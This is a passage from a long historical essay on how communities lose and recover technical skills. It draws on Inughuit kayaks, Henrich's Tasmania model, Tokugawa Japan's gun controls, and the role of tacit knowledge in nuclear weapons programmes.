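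How the skills returned is clearer. A shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led a group of Inuit on a years-long journey from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. At least 24 of his followers turned back. The rest reached Greenland and, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, met an Inuk named Arrutak near Etah in about 1863. He directed them to an Inughuit hunting camp about 30 kilometres to the south. The newcomers joined the community and taught its members to make kayaks, fish spears and bows again. If the loss dates from the 1820s, the Inughuit had gone without these tools for about 40 years.

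The Inughuit had met other outsiders before the migrants arrived. The first Greenlander the migrants saw had a wooden leg from an exploration ship's doctor. The explorers' ships would have reminded the Inughuit that people can travel by water, but the crews presumably couldn't build a kayak. Like the British laser builders, the Inughuit needed to meet someone who had already made the technology work.

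### The Tasmanian evidence

Tasmania is a much older and more disputed case. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and eventually left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. The Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose descendants live on the island today, had no known contact with the mainland from then until Europeans arrived.

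In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich drew on the work of the archaeologist Rhys Jones to argue that Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost a series of valuable skills. At European contact, their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people across Bass Strait, on the Australian mainland, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed spears and nets.

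This difference doesn't prove that the Tasmanians lost anything, because the mainlanders may have invented some of these things after the sea rose. Henrich writes that the Tasmanians lost them "or never developed" them. Only archaeological evidence can show an actual loss, and it consists mostly of bone tools and fish bones.

Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago, and no European visitor recorded one. Wear marks suggest that people had used some of them to make warm clothing, so Tasmanians may have lost that skill too.

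Fish bones are common in Tasmanian deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and disappear by about 3,800 years ago. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused fish with disgust, though they readily accepted other foods. Henrich suggests that people who grow up without fish find it slimy and repellent, much as he found the insect larvae his hosts ate in Peru. If so, the Tasmanians lost the wish to fish along with the skill, and would have had one less reason to reinvent it.

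But the Tasmanians may never have fished. The archaeologist Everett Bassett argued that the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not. The older claim that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire is weaker. Henrich accepts that a later investigation cast serious doubt on it and that at least some groups could probably make fire.

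### Henrich's model

Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities, rejecting Jones's idea of a "slow strangulation of the mind". He asked whether a useful skill could still decay if fewer people were learning it.

He imagined *N* people learning a skill such as making nets, and gave each of them a score for ability. The model works as follows:

1. Everyone tries to copy the best net-maker.
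2. Most learners do worse than the person they copy. The most common result falls short by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Results vary by an amount β (beta), because learners guess, experiment and make different mistakes. Now and then someone gets lucky and surpasses the best net-maker.
4. The next generation copies whoever is now the best.

A large group helps because its best member is likely to be further above the average. Henrich described the scores with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that results from repeatedly taking the highest value in a sample. With this curve, the best of *N* people scores about β ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner then falls short of the best by α − εβ, where ε (epsilon) is a constant of about 0.577. This loss is slightly smaller than α because a few lucky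 learners raise the average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in each generation:

change in average skill = β ln *N* − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Average skill stays level when this equals zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − ε. The smallest group that can sustain the skill is therefore

*N*\* = e^(α/β − ε)

where e is about 2.718. If α/β is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and *N*\* is about 616. A group with 700 learners would slowly improve, while one with 500 would slowly get worse. Each increase of 1 in α/β makes the necessary group about 2.7 times larger.

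The next table applies the formula to three hypothetical skills. The last three columns give the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | With 4,000 learners | With 800 learners | With 100 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −2.8 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill. He started from 4,000 inhabitants, counted only adults of one sex and left out older people, who were unlikely to take up anything new. If there had been 4,000 learners when the island was still joined to the mainland, a fall to 800 would have caused only the hardest skill in the table to decline. The decline would stop once people settled on a simpler tool they could pass on reliably.

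This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared, and why lost skills didn't return. A gifted person might reinvent a fish trap, but with too few learners the next few generations would lose the skill again, even if they knew that such a trap was possible.

Henrich didn't measure α or β for any real tool, so 616 is an illustration, not an estimate of how many people a craft needs. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel curve with an ordinary bell curve and got the same general result, with a somewhat lower risk of loss.

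### Did the Tasmanians have better things to do?

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up some skills for good reasons. Hunting seals and seabirds may have been a better use of their time than fishing, and grease and ochre on the skin may have kept out the weather better than clothing.

Henrich answered by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals and birds. Yet the Ona and Yahgan used bows, nets, barbed spears and bone tools, sewed animal skins into capes, and ate a lot of fish. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they had contact with peoples to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23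 foraging peoples.

The comparison makes it hard to blame the climate alone. But it involves only a few societies, which differed in many ways besides how many people their members could learn from.

### Whom do learners copy?

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to Henrich's assumption that learners could find and copy the most skilled person on a whole island. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that dropping it would strengthen his conclusion, because skills decay more easily when people can copy only the smaller pool of local experts.

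That answer holds only if learners seek out skilled people. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) pointed to simulations in which group size made no difference to skill when everyone copied a parent or whatever most people did. They also cited field studies suggesting that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

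Henrich and eight co-authors replied that Vaesen's group had considered only the extreme case, in which everyone copies their parents. Henrich's original paper had already let a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person while the rest copied their parents. The change in skill is then *p* times as large, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone better, as Aka foragers in central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. Henrich's side seems to have the stronger argument here. A small *p* would make the decline slow, but Tasmania was isolated for several hundred generations.

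Vaesen and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people who notice they are getting worse at something can practise more. A community that loses some of its best net-makers could also accept a smaller catch, store more food or rely on something else, instead of abandoning nets for a simpler tool.

Read also argued that local groups in Tasmania had been isolated from one another. Henrich conceded that his explanation would fail if the Tasmanians' ancestors had never exchanged ideas with the mainland, because the rising sea would then have cut no links. In his defence, he noted that hunting with dogs had spread quickly across Tasmania, and that stone from one quarry was found widely along the western and northern coasts. This is good evidence of contact within Tasmania, but little evidence of contact with the mainland 12,000 years ago. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical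 Model*, Read still maintained that the model contradicts the data on hunter-gatherers.

### How much did Tasmania lose?

The most damaging criticism of Henrich's model is that the Tasmanians gave up an easy skill and kept harder ones, whereas the model implies that the hardest skills should go first. Citing Andersson and Read (2016), Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and strung necklaces of pierced shells.

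Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' boats "seaworthy bark canoes", while Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them. In their 2016 reply, Henrich and colleagues left discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They may be right, since the theory has other support, but if the only certain loss is a sharpened bone tool, Tasmania is a much less useful example of a people losing many skills.

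Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools for getting food. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against other explanations, and only two supported it. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). The Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, so these results are more relevant to them than the farming study is. Henrich and colleagues object that census figures are the wrong measure, because what matters is how many people share information, including with their neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it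 means a fair test needs data on contact between groups as well as headcounts.

Henrich and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes a later experiment in which volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over successive rounds only when volunteers learned from a single person, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. But volunteers working alone improved about as much, so paper planes are a weak test of Henrich's model, which concerns skills that people can't easily work out for themselves.

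### What it took to lose a skill

The Inughuit case is the better guide, because nobody disputes that they lacked kayaks or that migrants brought them back. It also doesn't depend on Henrich's model, which describes a slow decline over generations, whereas an epidemic that kills every kayak-maker can end the skill at once.

The skill could be lost because so few people had it. A disease that killed 50 people would hardly affect boat-building in a large country, but it could kill every expert in a community of a few hundred. The survivors were then too isolated to ask anyone else. Inuit on Baffin Island kept building kayaks, and the Inughuit relearned the skill once some of those Inuit arrived.

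They had no written record either. Instructions might not have been enough to build a good kayak, but they would have given the survivors somewhere to start. Finally, the break in practice lasted long enough for those who remembered the skills to die or grow old. Prohibition was too short for that, and American brewers also had books and foreign colleagues.

People can sometimes relearn a lost skill. Henrich recounts a 1912 report that people on the Banks Islands in the Pacific lost the skill of making canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island were gradually relearning it, although their canoes were cruder than the old ones and unfit for travel beyond the local islands.

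A government trying to make a technology disappear would have to create similar conditions on purpose. Weapons laboratories can also lose practised skill when their experts retire, but they have archives and foreign counterparts, and their governments can pay people to try to recover it. The Inughuit lost the kayak by misfortune rather than by choice, and no one stopped them from getting it back when they had the chance.

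## Guns in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The best-known case of a society apparently choosing to give up a weapon is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese mastered firearms, then gave them up and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Enomoto writes in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that Japanese historians have rejected this account, but that most English-language writing on gun control still treats it as fact.

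### How guns arrived and spread

In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The traders had matchlock muskets, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. The island's lord bought two and told a sword maker, Yaita Kinbei, to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). Some historians think that pirates had already brought in muskets from South-East Asia. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that smiths in three places were making the new guns by 1545.

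Japan had excellent metalworkers, and its warlords were fighting a long civil war. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, says one side brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and about twenty years later Japan could land 40,000 in Korea. Galindo García thinks there were probably fewer gunners in 1575 than writers usually claim, but estimates that gun units made up about 30 per cent of the Japanese forces in Korea.

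### The shogunate's monopoly

Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and became shogun three years later. Many of the regional lords he now ruled had fought against him. In 1607 his government made Nagahama, a gunmaking centre that included the village of Kunitomo, the only place authorized to produce guns and gunpowder. Its smiths had to report to the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), before selling a gun, and they were forbidden to travel to other provinces or share their methods.

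Orders for guns fell, and some smiths switched to making swords or tools, or left Nagahama. Ieyasu then appointed a magistrate to keep the gunsmiths there and paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they wouldn't look for unauthorized customers. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones lived in the town. The stipend limited production, but it also kept the people who knew how to make guns together in one place.

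It is unclear how many guns Nagahama made. Galindo García gives 387 for the whole period from 1625 to 1673. But lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, which draws on Perrin, treats the 387 as a standing order repeated every two years, for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. That would be more than twenty times as many guns over the same period. Even at the higher rate, Nagahama would have needed about fifty years to make 10,000 guns.

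### What Perrin argued

Perrin thought the main reason for these controls was that the samurai, the hereditary warriors, resented guns. They had spent years training with sword, spear and bow, and now a peasant with a little instruction could shoot them dead. An essay in the Nippon Foundation's online library lists other reasons he gave, including contempt for Western culture and a belief among foreigners that Japan was too strong to invade. The essay calls it implausible that a country would decide how to defend itself on ethical or aesthetic grounds.

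Perrin was also thinking about nuclear weapons. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review, quotes his admission that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma. Perrin still thought Japan showed that people can "guide, and direct, and even stop" progress. The historian Watt accepted Perrin's account but doubted this lesson, because the events took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace. Later critics also disputed the account itself.

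### The guns that stayed

Galindo García cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation throughout the Tokugawa period, most of them left over from the civil wars. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, points out that the estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher. Villagers owned guns as well, and Enomoto gives several local counts from the work of Japanese historians:

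| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, some major districts | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain, some major districts | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages (955 households in 1745) | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 (authorized guns only) |

In 1745 Shiiba had nearly one gun for every two households. In Matsumoto, the warriors owned only 200 guns, and the peasants had at least five times as many.

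Farmers used the guns to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops, and hunters used them for game. In Matsumoto, inspectors counted 1,040 guns, of which 439 were for frightening animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. They confiscated the other 500. The controls on villagers were meant to license guns and limit who had them. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, and the village decided who could be trusted with it. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it to a neighbour because the village thought him selfish.

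The authorities' response to an armed revolt is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in the Amakusa uprising, and both sides used guns. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

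Villagers rarely shot at people after that. An ordinance of 1610 had threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Historians also describe an informal understanding that lords and protesters wouldn't fire on each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals.

The samurai kept their guns too, and seem to have been proud of them. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, found that lords displayed firearms in audience rooms and at parades, weddings and funerals. A screen painting shows ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers in the procession of a future shogun in 1642. This public display suggests that samurai did not think guns dishonourable. Lauro also found that shooting schools taught marksmanship as a martial art. Eight schools produced 72 scrolls on the subject between 1608 and 1621 alone.

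Perrin had some evidence that people had forgotten guns. He cited an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders barely knew how to use them. But that was a foreigner's impression of one island, which is much weaker evidence than registers in which villages listed their guns.

### Did peace or policy cause the decline?

Gunmaking did decline, and historians disagree about why. The blog post quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who wrote that they "went out of style because war ended". It also quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation.

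Neither peace nor the controls of 1607 can easily explain the decline in gun production on its own, because production in the port of Sakai rose after both. Major fighting between the lords ended in 1615, and the Amakusa uprising was over by 1638. Sakai, which had gone on making guns despite Nagahama's official monopoly, increased its output from about 290 a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s.

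Production then fell sharply twice, in the early 1670s after new restrictions in the region around Edo, and around 1704 after such rules were extended to the whole country. By then Sakai was making about 500 guns a year by one of Galindo García's figures and fewer than 50 by another. The timing suggests that the restrictions contributed. But gunmaking as a whole declined less than output at the famous centres, because local smiths had taken over much of the village trade. Smiths in Kunitomo couldn't accept private commissions until 1731, and those in Sakai couldn't until 1746.

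The most likely explanation combines peace and regulation. Peace ended the large-scale demand for guns, and regulation then reduced the remaining trade and drove some of it into secrecy. Without peace the rules would probably have failed, because warring lords would have had strong reasons to break them.

### Why the shogunate could control guns

The shogunate had advantages that few governments have had since. The best gunsmiths worked in a handful of towns, so officials could watch them, and the shogun could afford to pay a few dozen families to stay idle. Controlling Nagahama also let the shogunate restrict gunmaking, though not completely.

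The shogun also had power over the lords who bought guns. Each lord had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave his wife and heir there, effectively as hostages. The travel and the second household used up money that might have bought weapons. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns going into the city and for hostages trying to leave it. The shogunate had expelled the Portuguese by 1639, and it later confined Dutch traders to one port, which made it hard for a lord to buy guns abroad.

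Japan also faced little danger from other countries. After its invasions of Korea failed in the 1590s, it fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century. Unlike a European king, the shogun could let his gunsmiths go idle without risking invasion by a neighbour who had kept his at work.

People still evaded the controls. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai, in northern Japan, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking and then set up his own works, which operated until the nineteenth century. He evidently thought, as the laser builders did, that his men had to learn the craft in person. In the late 1830s inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages around Edo and registered many of the guns instead of punishing their owners.

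The policy failed Merkle's standard of 100 per cent compliance, yet for two centuries no lord used a secret arsenal to start a war. A few hundred hidden matchlocks couldn't defeat a shogun who had kept his own arsenal and could call on the other lords' troops. The case fits von Neumann's argument about enforcement better, because Ieyasu had already settled the lords' quarrels by winning the war.

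### Rearmament after 1853

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with a squadron of warships to press Japan to open its ports. Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks, although the 1840s to 1860s brought one of the largest revolutions in military technology, according to *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024). The shogunate could not afford to rearm alone, so it had to let the lords rearm too, even though they might become too strong to control.

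Most of the modern weapons came from abroad. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford, an American treaty opened Japan in 1854, and a series of agreements over the next ten years allowed foreign trade, including gun imports. Western merchants in Nagasaki and Yokohama sold rifles to several sides. From 1865 Japanese forces also adopted British and French drill, and the country gained an armoury with imported machinery. Some lords overthrew the shogunate, and civil war followed in 1868. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, calls the war the archipelago's first large-scale conflict in two centuries.

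In about 15 years, Japan went from matchlocks to a war fought largely with modern rifles. It adopted a service rifle of its own design, the Murata, in 1880, 27 years after Perry arrived.

Japan had never lost the matchlock, so neither figure is really a reconstitution time. Howell's 2009 article cites a receipt from 1729 in which a Kunitomo gunsmith charged the village of Sanbagawa for repairing 35 guns and fitting seven of them with new barrels. The village used these guns as farm tools but could turn them back into weapons almost at once. When the authorities called for armed men in 1864, it promised two hunters and twelve farmers with guns.

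Japan had missed two centuries of improvements made elsewhere, but it acquired them quickly because foreigners were willing to sell them. A country that gives up a technology while others keep developing it may therefore rearm faster than it could by relying on its own workshops. But the others may arrive with better weapons before it has rearmed, as happened to Japan.

### Was it a relinquishment?

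The Japanese kept making and owning guns but largely stopped developing them, so the century without guns listed in *The Futility of Prohibition* was not a ban on guns. They had known of flintlocks, which need no burning cord, since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. Probably no one decided against better guns on principle. Smiths had little reason to invent because they could sell only what the shogun approved, and farmers could scare off boars with the guns they had.

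A weaker version of Perrin's claim still holds. The Tokugawa government kept the output of its main gunmaking centres far below what they could produce, and gun technology, which had advanced rapidly in wartime, barely changed for two hundred years. In reply to the historians, the blogger fairly points out that few people would complain if nuclear weapons fell out of use only because peace had made them irrelevant.

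The shogun restricted other people's guns but kept his own. He did this after defeating the lords most likely to object, and it made him safer. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a ruler would accept a restriction that left him weaker.

Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after the Second World War, rather than to Tokugawa rule. The occupiers ordered the Japanese government to disarm the population. The government at first resisted the order and tried to keep swords out of it. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated nearly 400,000 rifles, more than 380,000 hunting guns and about 900,000 swords.

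## Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

Perrin hoped that Japan's example would encourage people who wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that governments can dismantle their bombs but can't uninvent them. A group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded, "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the conventional wisdom that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Drawing on Collins's work on tacit knowledge, they argued that if nobody designed or made a bomb for perhaps two generations, the practised skill could die out, and anyone who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it.

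### What anyone can read

Much of the explicit knowledge behind nuclear weapons has been public since 1945, when the United States government published a history of its wartime bomb project to inform public debate and head off lurid speculation. By 1946, a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had reportedly used the history to calculate the size of an atomic bomb. Undergraduates at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents.

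Attempts to protect the remaining secrets sometimes backfired. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, and the case drew attention to the author's guesses and seemed to confirm some of them. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that nobody could make this information secret again.

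The best evidence that published knowledge might be enough to design a nuclear weapon comes from the Nth Country Experiment. In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons, China was about to become the fifth, and Pentagon officials wondered which country would be the last, or *n*th. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the Livermore weapons laboratory in California recruited three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. It asked them to use only unclassified sources to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

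The three physicists began in the university library, where they found a lot of material from Atoms for Peace, an American programme to spread civilian nuclear energy. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing. An intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists submitted their final design in 1967 after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. One of the physicists later said that their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work".

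Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium or uranium rather than know-how. The experiment shows that three capable people could learn to design a bomb without a teacher, which no one had managed with Collins's laser. But the designers who calculated the team's test results had years of experience, and their answers would have carried some of their judgement. A small country working alone would have to build the equipment, run the tests and interpret the results itself.

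The bomb was designed on paper but never built. A paper design leaves out producing the nuclear material, manufacturing the parts and managing the people who do the work.

### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

The wartime physicists also expected the practical work to be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, telling him that a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium.

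Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but most of the surprises were in engineering. The physicists had thought they could buy one major component from the army or navy, but they ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists skilled at handling tiny samples. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors differed from the earlier laboratory samples so much that they had to abandon one of their designs, and Oppenheimer's colleagues had to talk him out of resigning.

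Even the theoretical work required more than equations. The group's early work on one central problem was too formal and mathematical. According to a later account, the group got most of the simple intuitions behind its physical understanding from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist in fluid dynamics.

In April 1943, new recruits at Los Alamos heard five lectures that summarized nearly all the relevant nuclear physics, so the next two years of work are a rough measure of what else was needed to build a bomb. It is less clear how much of this knowledge was tacit. Los Alamos may mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, which could have been written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the history suggested that much of it was tacit, but they admitted that historians of the project had not been trying to answer this question.

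### The designers' judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current or retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they still didn't think the programs were enough. One said the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50. Designers adjusted each program until it reproduced the results of earlier nuclear tests, and they regarded a new prediction as pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25 per cent of it.

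The rest was judgement about which approximations to make and which results to trust. New designers learned it by working beside senior ones, and took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also required judgement. Factories reported nicks and scratches on individual parts to the laboratories, where designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

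Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee thought the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976, while another put the figure nearer 70. Both estimates are smaller than the Inughuit population when it lost the kayak, though the designers had archives and thousands of colleagues in related work.

Many of the interviewees had a reason to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the argument that computers can't replace experience helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

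A larger difficulty is that nearly all of them had worked on advanced warheads, which were made as small and light as possible and left little margin for error. Their employer also wanted to be certain that each weapon would perform as specified. A country making its first bomb could accept a heavy one and considerable doubt about its yield. It might only need its enemies to believe that the bomb would probably work.

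### Copying the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the known nuclear weapons programmes to test whether documents are enough to build a bomb. If they were, a country that obtained a proven design should have been able to build one much faster than the Americans had. Most of the dates below are approximate.

| Country | Serious work began | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
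| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Its own Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Papers left by Soviet advisers |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unconfirmed reports of Soviet help |

The Soviet team had a diagram and description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, decided that copying the bomb would be safer than relying on his own group's design. When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The information saved them from pursuing as many approaches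 as the Americans had.

Britain seemed to have the best chance of copying the American bomb quickly. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs, whom the British had not yet caught spying, was especially helpful. But the mission had not worked on everything, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to make it. In 1944 planners had expected the country's whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, so their finished bomb was not a copy.

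American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. One official reportedly remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and Pakistan still took several years to master part of the technology.

These histories support the idea that documents don't replace skill, but the number of years each country took is a poor measure of how much skill it lacked. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb. At the wartime peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors, a much larger effort than designing the bomb. Britain was also short of money, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that nobody can tell from this record how long the design work would have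 taken if the material had been available from the start.

Livermore is the only case without this problem. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, it could use the existing American stock of nuclear material and read the Los Alamos documents. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955, about two and a half years after it opened. However, it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures might show only that new designs are risky.

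As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first bomb worked when tested. This counts against the view that the necessary skill is almost impossible to acquire without a teacher. The foreign teams taught themselves, though it took years of work and large staffs.

Skill also seems to have mattered less after the first bomb. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight years.

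### What Iraq could buy

By the 1970s a country could buy many things that Los Alamos had to invent. Computers had replaced the rooms of women working mechanical calculators, and commercial firms sold specialized machines for metalworking and testing. If buying such equipment could remove the need for skill, Iraq should have benefited more than most countries, because it had money, many trained scientists and engineers, and a government determined to succeed.

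International inspectors examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. They found that Iraq had searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained useful computer programs. It had bought equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Sweden and Japan, although foreign authorities had intercepted some orders. Yet after about 15 years it had no bomb. It had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but an American weapons designer who reviewed them called them all primitive. Experts disagreed about how close Iraq was to a working bomb.

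One reason for the delay was that Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards the harder task of enriching uranium. The other was a shortage of experienced people, which one assessment called the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel". A machine can do a difficult step, but someone still has to choose the right machine, fit it into the process and recognize when its output is bad. Management is also hard to buy. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions that can run a large construction project among the things a country needs for a bomb, along with physicists, computers and processing plants.

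Iraq is only one case, and its equipment dates from before 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves noted that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people build more skill into machines. Iraq's failure with 1980s machines is therefore limited evidence about what a country could do with later ones.

### Skill as friction

MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that not everything would have to be reinvented. People would almost certainly still know that nuclear weapons can be built, and that knowledge had encouraged earlier programmes. The French government had doubted that any country but a superpower could build a nuclear weapon until Britain did so in 1952. China's test in 1964 similarly encouraged developing countries. Those working on later programmes also knew which broad approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one.

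Some of the necessary skill would survive in other industries too. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* examines where would-be nuclear states find workers other than unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the most important alternative source of skill was civilian nuclear power, whose engineers handle similar materials and solve some of the same problems. Another was military work on conventional explosives. A world that gave up nuclear weapons but kept its nuclear power stations would still train people in some of the skills needed to build the weapons.

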